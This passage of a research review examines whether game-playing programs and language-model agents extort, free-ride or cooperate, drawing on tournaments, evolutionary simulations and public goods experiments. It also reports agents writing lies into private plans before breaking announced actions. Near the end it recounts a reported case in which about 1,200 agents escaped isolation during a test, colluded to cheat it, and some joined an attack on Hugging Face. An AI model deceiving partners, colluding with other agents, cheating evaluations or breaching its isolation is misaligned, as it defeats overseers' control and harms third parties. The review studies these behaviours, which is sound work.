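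Voters tended to favour such behaviour. After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed less than those who lost, and selfish representatives usually stayed selfish after re-election. These representatives resemble an AI agent that acts for a user, because the people who choose them benefit from their stubbornness while others are left worse off.

Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners, but this is a looser use of the term. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extortioner's own responses make it profitable for the other player to cooperate. In the collective-risk game, much of the incentive to cooperate comes from the threshold. A player who gives little whatever the others do can still leave them with a choice between paying more and probably losing everything. Milinski and colleagues suggest that this high cost of refusing may explain why people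 accepted exploitation more readily here than in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Extortion and language models

No experiment since 2025 appears to have tested whether a learning agent or a language-model agent can extort people. In the closest evidence, language models are the targets of extortion. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round games against the four programs from the 2014 experiment, with 50 games per program.

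The people in that experiment cooperated 34 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. The gap was 53 points for Qwen3-8B and 33 for a small DeepSeek model, both of which reason step by step before answering. A third reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, as did Gemma-3-12B, which answers without extended reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, which also answers without extended reasoning, cooperated 12 points more with the extortionate programs. It was more likely to cooperate after the program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

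Under extortion, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection. This looks like the refusal seen in people, but some of Qwen's written reasoning suggests a different cause. The model calculated the expected payoff of a single round, found that defecting always gives a higher payoff, and ignored how its choice would affect the program's later moves. Low cooperation can therefore result from short-sighted calculation, with no apparent concern for fairness.

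Jung and colleagues then reminded Qwen that maximising each round's payoff may not give the highest total score. Qwen cooperated more steadily with the generous programs, but its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed quickly, even though cooperating would have earned it more. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may give in to extortion because doing so earns them more. If so, they would lose less to mutual defection but be easier to exploit.

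## Do exploitative programs win tournaments, and at whose cost?

In a round-robin tournament, every program plays every other one, and programs are ranked by total points, not by games won. An extortionate program outscores the partner it exploits, but it can still rank below programs that cooperate with each other.

The next table shows what three simple programs earn in games of 200 rounds, with the same payoffs as before.

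| Own score against | Constant defector | Tit for tat | Constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 200 | 204 | 1,000 |
| Tit for tat | 199 | 600 | 600 |
| Constant cooperator | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The defector gets 5 points from tit for tat in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199. Tit for tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the others. What these scores add up to depends on who enters:

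| Entrants | Defector's total | Each tit for tat | Each constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 defector, 3 tit for tat | 612 | 1,399 | – |
| The same and 1 constant cooperator | 1,612 | 1,999 | 1,800 |
| The same and 2 constant cooperators | 2,612 | 2,599 | 2,400 |

The defector wins every game in all three tournaments but finishes last in the first two. In the third it comes first by 13 points, although it would have earned 3,000 by playing tit for tat, 388 more than it earned by defecting. It wins because its defection lowers every rival's score by more than that, by 401 points for each tit for tat player and 600 for each constant cooperator.

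### Sneaking and probing

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a tournament with 14 programs, mostly from game theorists, and one that moved at random. Tit for tat won. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes an entry called JOSS that played tit for tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other player cooperated.

In the game that Axelrod prints, JOSS first defected without provocation on the sixth move. Tit for tat defected in return on the seventh, JOSS did the same on the eighth, and the two continued to defect in turn. If JOSS makes another unprovoked defection during such an exchange, both players defect on the same move, and neither cooperates again.

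On average, a 200-round game between JOSS and tit for tat has about 10 rounds of mutual cooperation, 19 of alternating defection and 171 of mutual defection. JOSS earns about 251 points and tit for tat about 246. Without JOSS's extra defections, each would have earned 600, so JOSS gains a 5-point lead but both programs lose about 350 points.

Another entry, DOWNING, estimated how often the other player cooperated after DOWNING had cooperated and after it had defected. If the two rates were similar, it defected, because its own cooperation seemed to have no effect on the other player. Axelrod called it the most important "kingmaker", an entry that does badly itself but largely determines how the top entries rank.

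*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the second tournament, whose 62 entrants knew the results of the first. Some wrote programs that tested whether the other player could be exploited. TESTER defected in the first round. If the other player ever defected, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it soon began defecting every second round. TRANQUILIZER first established mutual cooperation, then added single defections, in at most a quarter of rounds as long as its own score held up.

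How much a partner loses to these programs depends on how it reacts. TESTER and tit for tat each earn 599 points over 200 rounds, one fewer than if TESTER had not probed. A constant cooperator earns about 300 against TESTER, which earns about 800. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, does just as badly. It would have won the first tournament but did much worse in the second. Partners lose less to TRANQUILIZER. If it defects in a quarter of rounds and the partner doesn't retaliate, it earns 3.5 points a round and the partner earns 2.25.

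TESTER finished 46th of 63 in the original tournament and 36th in a rerun reported in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). In the rerun, entrants' scores against five programs, including the probers TESTER and TRANQUILIZER, explained about 96% of the variation in overall scores.

### Winning games but not tournaments

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger tournament, in which 204 programs played each other. The results show the gap between winning games and earning points. The last column below was calculated for this report from the paper's figures. For example, both players defected in 80% of the constant defector's rounds, so its partners earned 1 point in each of those rounds and 0 in the rest.

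| Program | Rank | Games won | Own score per round | Partners' score per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 69 | 0% | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Extortioner with a factor of 2 | 200 | 85% | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Constant defector | 203 | 93% | 1.81 | 0.80 |

The extortioner and the defector earn almost the same, but the defector does far more damage to its partners.

Knight and colleagues (2024) also tested which of the other programs behaved like extortioners, whatever rule they followed. They estimated each program's four probabilities of cooperating from its moves, then measured their distance from the nearest set of probabilities that enforces a fixed, unequal split. By this measure, JOSS is very nearly an extortioner with a factor of 1.24, although its author wrote it three decades before Press and Dyson published their proof.

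The estimates are reliable only with a long record of play. In a sample game of 20 rounds, an extortioner that cooperates with probability one half after being exploited did so only one time out of five.

The method showed that the top programs extorted or exploited many low-ranking programs but cooperated with other strong ones. The winner earned 2.94 points a round and won 23% of its games. Researchers had trained these programs to score highly in such tournaments, which presumably gave them an advantage in this one. Still, their results show that a program can benefit from exploitation if it recognises which opponents it can exploit.

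### Why the field decides the ranking

A program's total is the sum of its scores against each opponent, so an exploitative program's rank depends on how many opponents don't retaliate when it defects. Suppose one constant defector enters a large field of tit for tat players and constant cooperators. Tit for tat averages close to 600 points a game. The defector gets 204 from each tit for tat player and 1,000 from each constant cooperator, so it averages 600 only if almost half the field cooperates unconditionally. In a small field, a smaller share is enough, because the defector reduces each rival's total by a larger proportion.

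The second tournament was unfavorable to exploitative programs. Many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with tit for tat, and Knight and colleagues (2025) found that players cooperated in 75% of moves. They ran the original code 25,000 times, and tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which switched to defecting against opponents that seemed random or hostile, won 31%. Chance could therefore have produced a different winner even with the same entrants.

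When Knight and colleagues added 209 programs from a modern collection, tit for tat dropped out of the top 16. Most of the leaders were trained programs that exploited weaker entrants.

Mistakes also favour players who cooperate a little less. When each move had a 1% chance of being switched to its opposite, cooperation among the original entrants fell from 75% to 65%. The winner cooperated in 61% of moves and tit for tat in 70%. But tit for tat had still won when Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1% chance of misreading the other player's last move, so the effect of errors also depends on which programs compete.

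### When players copy success

A tournament's field is fixed, but in a lasting group a successful strategy may attract imitators. Under payoff-biased imitation, players tend to copy whoever earned more. One common formula, which Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) use in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, is

chance that A copies B = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (B's payoff − A's payoff)))

Here s is the strength of selection. When s is 1, A has an 88% chance of copying B if B earned 2 points more than A, a 50% chance if they earned the same, and a 12% chance if B earned 2 points less. When s is 0, players ignore payoffs and copy at random.

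Extortioners do badly under this rule because their success brings them together. Two extortioners hold each other to mutual defection, so neither earns any surplus. Now suppose one newcomer who always cooperates joins them, making a population of N. The newcomer earns a surplus in all of its N − 1 games. Each extortioner earns a larger surplus, by its extortion factor, but only in its one game with the newcomer. The newcomer therefore earns more overall whenever

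N − 1 > extortion factor

With a factor of 3, extortioners are vulnerable once the population has more than four members. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found the same threshold for win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. In their simulations with all strategies based on the previous round, extortion did well only in populations of up to about 10.

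Players who always cooperate do not drive extortioners out completely, because an extortioner surrounded by cooperators earns more than they do. With the earlier factor-of-3 program, a large population settles at about 44% extortioners. Everyone, including the extortioners, then averages 2.52 points a round instead of 3. Tit-for-tat players do drive extortioners out, because they earn 3 with each other and hold extortioners to about 1.

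### Extortion as a step toward cooperation

Extortioners can still help a population that is stuck in mutual defection. A lone cooperator among constant defectors earns nothing, so nobody copies it, but a lone extortioner earns 1 point a round, the same as the defectors, and can spread by luck. Once extortioners are common, cooperating becomes worthwhile, because a constant cooperator gets 1.91 points a round from them while they get 1 from each other. More cooperative strategies can then take over.

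To test this, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen ran their simulations again without extortioners or similar strategies. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation. Extortioners help by replacing worse strategies and then disappearing. Adding them to a group that already cooperates would lower its earnings. The improvement may also be temporary, because unconditional cooperators can gradually replace the generous strategies that follow extortion, which allows selfish strategies to spread again.

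Extortion can last if the extortioners and their targets belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because the extortioners then never play each other. But once the targets always cooperate, an extortioner can earn 5 points a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting, and if many do so, the targets have no reason to keep cooperating. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion survived when the extortioners' side adapted more slowly than the other. In a simulation of host organisms and the microbes living in them, slowly evolving hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

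A company's AI agent might be in the hosts' position if it stays the same for months while its customers adjust within days. People seem able to adapt this way, since the students gradually gave in to a program they knew to be fixed. However, customers can often go elsewhere, unlike the microbes in the simulation.

### Learners that look only at their own score

Players can also learn by trial and error. McAvoy and colleagues paired their selfish learners, which change strategy only to raise their own score, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where a cooperator gives the other player twice what it gives up. Only about 6% of 100,000 pairs that started from random strategies ended up cooperating. Most settled into mutual defection, although neither learner aimed to harm the other.

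When the fairness-minded learner described earlier replaced one of the two learners, most pairs came to cooperate, even if both began by always defecting. When the two scores are equal but low, this learner accepts changes that raise the pair's total, so it sometimes cooperates even though this lowers its own score. Some of these changes make its cooperation depend on the other's, and the selfish learner then gains by cooperating. The fairness-minded learner needs to aim for both a higher total and equal scores. The selfish learner exploited one that aimed only for a higher total, and one that aimed only for equality ended up with equal but low scores.

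McAvoy and colleagues then let the two ways of learning compete. Selfish learning won if players compared results after fewer than about 20 learning steps. If they compared results after about 60 steps, the fairness-minded rule could spread from one player in a thousand. A developer who picks agents after a brief trial might therefore choose the selfish kind, even if it earns less in the long run. Selfish learning also persists in some games where selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff, though that total may be split unequally.

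### Strategies written by language models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote the tournament entries. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. One prompt just described the game, another had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and a third presented a real-world scenario, such as a trade negotiation, before explaining the game. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into code, and the programs played games of 1,000 rounds.

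The table shows average points per round. In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by its opposite.

| Model and prompt | Aggressive strategy | Its cooperative partner | Two cooperative strategies, each | The same with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, scenario | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.82 | 2.74 |
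| Claude, plain | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude, self-criticism | 2.18 | 2.10 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude, scenario | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

In every row, the aggressive strategy outscored its cooperative partner but earned less than a cooperative strategy would have in its place. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies reduced a cooperative partner's score by almost half. Claude's reduced it slightly more and scored barely higher than the partner. Aggression earned more than cooperation only against another aggressive strategy, and only with the plain prompt.

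Willis and colleagues (2025) found that self-criticism raised the scores of aggressive strategies, mainly by making them cooperate more, which also helped their partners. With GPT-4o, the partner's loss fell from 1.45 points a round to 0.46. Willis and colleagues worry that self-criticism makes aggressive strategies more viable. It does give a user who wants an aggressive agent more reason to choose the self-criticised version, but each such agent does less harm than one made without self-criticism.

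Errors hurt Claude's cooperative strategies most. With the plain prompt, these strategies lost almost a third of their score when paired with each other, because retaliating for accidental defections led to long runs of mutual defection. The scenario prompt largely prevented this.

The strategies then competed in populations of 12. In each step, one player was copied, with a probability proportional to its earnings, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until only one attitude remained. The table shows how often aggression won in 100 runs. If earnings made no difference, each attitude's share of wins would match its initial share of the population.

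| Aggressive players at the start | By chance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with errors | Claude | Claude with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12, plain prompt | 33% | 14% | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| 4 of 12, self-criticism | 33% | 19% | 28% | 16% | 37% |
| 8 of 12, plain prompt | 67% | 66% | 59% | 36% | 41% |
| 8 of 12, self-criticism | 67% | 49% | 63% | 50% | 60% |

None of these results is clearly above chance, so competition did not favour aggression. But competition often failed to remove aggression, especially from populations that began mostly aggressive. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help aggression by making it harder to recognise. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that errors narrow the gaps in earnings and so make luck matter more. Most of the results with errors do move toward the chance level.

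### Language models as players

In other tournaments, the model chooses each move itself. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) matched language models with 240 classical strategies and concluded that the models did at least as well as the best of them. Their evidence is weak. They do not name the models or publish a ranking by total score, and they chart wins and score margins, on which a constant defector would do very well. They also report that a model cooperated 81% of the time and averaged 4.25 points, which is impossible if both figures cover the same rounds, because such a player could earn at most 3.37 points a round. They also observed that the models settled into cooperation with cooperative programs and moved toward defection against hostile ones, which is more plausible.

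The length of the game matters as much as the mix of opponents. With the payoffs used here, constant cooperation is the best reply to tit for tat only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. Below that, defecting every second round scores higher. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven tournaments that mixed classic strategies with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The chance of another round was 90% or 75% in the main tournaments and 25% in a stress test. A Bayesian algorithm, which revises its estimates as evidence comes in, did well throughout, so the last tournament set it against models from all three companies.

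In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the prompt states that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. A player who reasons backward from the last round then has grounds to defect from the start, so defection here is weak evidence of a general tendency to exploit. The experiments also include fixed programs as opponents, so every model faces the same set of them.

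The goal a model is given can also change how it plays. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six copies of a small open model played each other, either individually or in two teams of three. Two of the three models tested, Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals. The third, Cogito, cooperated most when it played only rivals, which Tonini and Galke think may reflect a poorer grasp of the game. But individual players were told to seek the highest personal score, while players facing both teammates and rivals were told to seek the highest group score as well, so the extra cooperation may have come from the instructions rather than the rivalry.

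## Do language models exploit others without being told to?

If a prompt tells a model to earn the highest personal score, its defection is weak evidence of what it would do by default. To find that out, researchers have to explain the game without giving the model a goal. Two studies from 2025 did this with public goods games, and both found that models trained to reason at length before answering generally cooperate less than models that answer directly.

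### Mixing reasoning and non-reasoning models

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, set up a one-shot, four-player game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four players. A contributor therefore gets back only 50 points from their own 100. The prompt did not name the game, and it described the preferable strategy as uncertain. Each model made the choice 100 times.

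| Company | Answers directly | Cooperated | Reasons first | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |

The two models in each row may differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason. When it had to write out five or six steps before deciding, its cooperation rate dropped by about 60%. More steps did not bring the rate back up, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. The model's training stayed the same, so the extra reasoning probably caused the drop. However, DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without extra reasoning.

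Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds. The players saw each round's results but did not know how long the game would last. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time at the start and o1 20%. The next table shows the expected gain in one round for every mix, calculated from those two rates. Gains are in points above the 100 that each player has if nobody contributes.

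| Group | Each GPT-4o | Each o1 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 95 | – | 380 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 57.5 | 132.5 | 305 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 20 | 95 | 230 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | −17.5 | 57.5 | 155 |
| 4 o1 | – | 20 | 80 |

A single o1 gains 37.5 points more than a member of an all-GPT-4o group, and each of its three partners gains 37.5 less. When two o1 players free-ride, each gains 95 points, the same as a member of an all-GPT-4o group, while each GPT-4o player gains 75 less.

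The two models' behaviour then moved closer together. GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on, especially in groups with more o1 players, and o1 cooperated somewhat more. In groups with two of each, overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Most of the loss came directly from replacing two GPT-4o players with o1, which reduced the group's total by 150 points a round from the start. The later decline in cooperation reduced it by a little over 30 more points a round, assuming that cooperation ended not far below 50%.

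Over ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals seem to exclude the endowments. If so, the maximum is 4,000, and the groups' efficiency was about 0.98 and 0.19. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. Someone who compared their scores within a mixed group would choose o1, even though each o1 added to a group lowered the group's total.

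The o1 model also enforced cooperation less often than GPT-4o. In a separate game, a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had harmed someone else. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 did so 59% of the time. Of the DeepSeek models, the reasoning model punished more often in this game, so reasoning does not always weaken enforcement.

### When the group can reward and punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to discourage free-riding. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent joined one of two institutions with separate pots, only one of which let members reward or punish each other. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost the giver 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The agents' labels changed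 every round, so none could build a reputation.

The researchers found four patterns over time. Groups could become more cooperative, become less cooperative, swing between the two, or hardly change.

| Pattern | Model | Contribution (of 20) | Share giving 5 or less | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cooperative | Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| More cooperative | GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
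| More cooperative | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| More cooperative | GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| Hardly changing | o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| Hardly changing | o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| Unstable | o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| Unstable | o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| Less cooperative | o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The models in the top four rows answer directly, and the others reason first. People in the experiment that inspired this design gave 18.3 tokens, so only Llama matched them. The clearest free-rider is o1-mini, whose contributions eventually fell to zero. In one explanation, it wrote that the others had been giving around 10 tokens and that giving nothing would therefore maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini at its low and medium reasoning settings gave about half its tokens whatever happened, which is hardly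 exploitation. Its average contribution also rose with more reasoning, although the figures for the high setting and for o1-preview come from a single run each.

Higher contributions did not always make a group richer. Agents earn 40 tokens each if nobody contributes or punishes, and every contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. With high reasoning, o3-mini's contributions should have raised its earnings to about 47.5 tokens, but it earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment must explain the difference, because each punishment removes 4 tokens from the group's total. GPT-4o hardly punished, and it earned slightly more than Llama despite contributing 5 fewer tokens.

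### Longer memories

Models that cooperate at first may stop because of what they remember. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play copies of themselves in four games of up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds each agent could see. The prompt instructed agents to aim for long-term reward and gave a 99% chance of another round, so they had good reason to maintain cooperation.

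Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In a three-player public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 75% of the time when it was shown the last two rounds and 4% when it was shown the last 80. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92% to 21%, but five of the seven models almost always cooperated when shown at least one past round. Having no memory was usually worse than having a short one, because an agent that is shown no history cannot reciprocate.

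A long record keeps old defections visible to the model. In a trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the prompt did not cause the decline in cooperation. Cooperation also tended to decline less when models did not write out their reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time with written reasoning and 100% without it.

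Agents with long memories also hurt partners with short ones. When one Llama-4-Scout agent saw 80 rounds of history and its partner saw two, the partner cooperated 28 percentage points more often. In a public goods game with GPT-OSS-20B, a lone short-memory agent cooperated 33 points more than its two long-memory partners and so contributed more to the public good. The long-memory agents were free-riding on it, even if they were reacting to old defections and did not plan to exploit anyone.

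### Lies, trust and who pays the bill

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, agents wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Afterwards, they rated how much they trusted each of the others from 1 to 5. The prompts did not tell agents to lie, but they did tell them to maximise their own payout, so defection here does not count as unprompted.

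How often agents did something other than what they had announced depended on the game. Claude never did so in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it did so 62% of the time in a game where one player has to volunteer for the others. In the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already written the lie into their private plan in more than 90% of those cases.

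The clearest exploitation came in a game in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 points and the other four get 1.8 each.

Groups of five GPT-5.2 agents or five Claude agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each. Groups of five Llama agents earned 2.99 points each. The Llama agents almost always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they broke 98% of their announcements without harming anyone. The next table covers mixed groups in which the one agent running a different model announced first.

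| Group | Odd one out | Each of the other four | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 10.3 |
| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 10.5 |
| 1 GPT-5.2, 4 Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 14.6 |
| 1 Claude, 4 Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 13.8 |

Compared with an all-Llama group, a single Claude agent earned 3 points more and each of the four Llama agents earned about 1 point less, so the group's total fell by only 1.2 points. Each expensive order lowers that total by 1, so the earnings roughly indicate who ordered what. About 90% of Claude's orders were expensive, while about 92% of the Llama agents' orders were still cheap. Because the Llama agents barely reacted, there was almost no indirect loss, but exploiting them remained profitable for all ten rounds.

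Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama adjusts its behaviour to what others announce, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. This may not explain the results for every mix of agents, because when two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT-5.2 agents. The gaps were also much smaller in the public goods game, at most 0.45 points.

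The trust scores are a poor guide to cooperation. Agents in all-Llama groups gave each other an average score of 1.07 out of 5 while cooperating almost perfectly. When Claude and GPT-5.2 were in the same group, they soon began to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4 although everyone was still defecting, so the scores seem to measure whether agents do what they announce.

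In the public goods game, trust and cooperation rose together in all-Claude groups. The average trust score went from 1 to 4.2 and, judging by earnings, contributions grew from nothing to about 2 of 5 tokens. GPT-5.2 agents had the same instruction to maximise their payout but ended up contributing almost nothing.

### Playing against a supposed copy

A player that cares only about its own score might cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Long and Teplica tested whether models behave differently when they think they face themselves in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025). GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, in 20-round public goods games with 10 points per round. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the same model.

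When both players received only the rules, falsely telling them that they were playing against a copy of themselves changed contributions by at most about half a point. The effect was larger when the prompt also set a goal. Players contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less to a supposed copy when both were told to favour the common good, and 2 to 3.3 points more when both were told to favour themselves.

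Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking for reasons or reminding the models of their opponent's identity in each round. The larger differences shrank to less than 0.7 points for the same pairs of prompts, and some changed direction. The reminders may have made the models suspicious, since Claude sometimes commented on them and in one game counted seven of them. In another experiment with four real copies, Claude agents with the common-good prompt gave up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing themselves, the opposite of the original result. So there is little evidence that models reliably favour or exploit their own copies.

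### Models that cooperate more than people

Models have been generous in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all cooperated at least as much as a typical person against opponents that defected at different rates. Llama 3 was nevertheless exploitative except against opponents that always cooperated, which are the easiest to exploit. In another experiment, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once.

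Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people whose partners changed between rounds. The people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites four other studies that found that models cooperated substantially more than people in a range of social dilemmas.

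The tendency to cooperate extends to newer and larger models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models from 2025 and 2026 and found a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agents also cooperated almost constantly when their group had no persistent defectors. However, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models tend to defect in single-shot games.

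Repetition probably explains part of this difference, but it is not enough by itself. In Li and Shirado's experiment, groups made up only of o1 agents cooperated only about 20% of the time over ten rounds, perhaps because the prompt left future interaction uncertain.

Agents have also cooperated outside games. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with thousands of agents. Each had its own task and was supposed to be isolated from the others. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and began working together to cheat the test. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model.

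Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Nobody had told them to help each other, but their written reasoning showed a general inclination to help their "peers". This suggests that reasoning models do not always put their own score first.

However, the agents that made the sacrifice often gave up little. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and one pressed its target by pointing out that the target had no chance of scoring anyway. Many of the tasks were also impossible to solve honestly. The agents' cooperation harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face, so it resembles the collusion that Tewolde and colleagues warn about.

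### Why models defect

Instructions to maximise one's own payoff explain some of the defection, but models also defected in the two public goods studies that gave them no goal. They may have adopted a goal of their own, as in one trial by Li and Shirado where GPT-4o broke the decision into five steps and the last was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Giving models a cooperative goal does not guarantee cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other at no cost. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%.

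Models might also defect because they recognise the game from textbooks, which teach that a rational player contributes nothing. The prompt used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues called the game a public goods game. Agents in groups whose cooperation declined appealed to the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents in cooperative groups. But when the researchers presented the game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. Li and Shirado found widespread defection without naming the game. A model can still recognise the game from its payoffs, so these checks weaken the textbook explanation without ruling it out. Recognition also can't explain why GPT-4o, which was presumably trained on the same textbooks, cooperated until it had to reason.

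That leaves training, which was already producing exploitation before language models existed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from only a score. It can learn to defect without being told to, as the selfish learners studied by McAvoy and colleagues did. *Playing Against the Machine* cites a comparison of people with Q-learning programs, which estimate how much each action will earn. The same economic conditions encouraged cooperation in both, but the programs cooperated less than people when cooperating was risky.

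Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes language models' immediate responses generous, while reasoning methods carry over a competitive approach from games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is speculative. A simpler possibility is that step-by-step reasoning leads models into the kind of short-sighted calculation that Jung and colleagues saw in Qwen.

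Training can also change how a model reasons about a dilemma. Liu and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Its cooperation also rose in the other three games, including from 35% to 100% in the trust game. Since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to reason ahead, but it also cooperated in games that used different names for the actions.

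The self-sacrifice that METR documented might come from training as well. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from the sociologist Or Rubin. Models may give in to pressure because their training rewards agreeableness, they may imitate the solidarity in human writing, or developers may have rewarded groups of agents for shared success. If the third hypothesis is right, developers can make agents more or less willing to exploit each other by choosing whose success to reward.

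Because companies train each model differently, results for one may not apply to its successor. The evidence that reasoning models free-ride without being told to comes mainly from o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which are about two years old. Researchers have tested newer models mostly under other conditions, for example by telling GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise payouts. Repeating Li and Shirado's mixed-group experiments with current models would be the most direct way to update the evidence. This should be affordable, since Shi and colleagues estimate that their half a million model calls cost about $1,700.

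## How does the damage grow with the number of exploitative agents and the size of the group?

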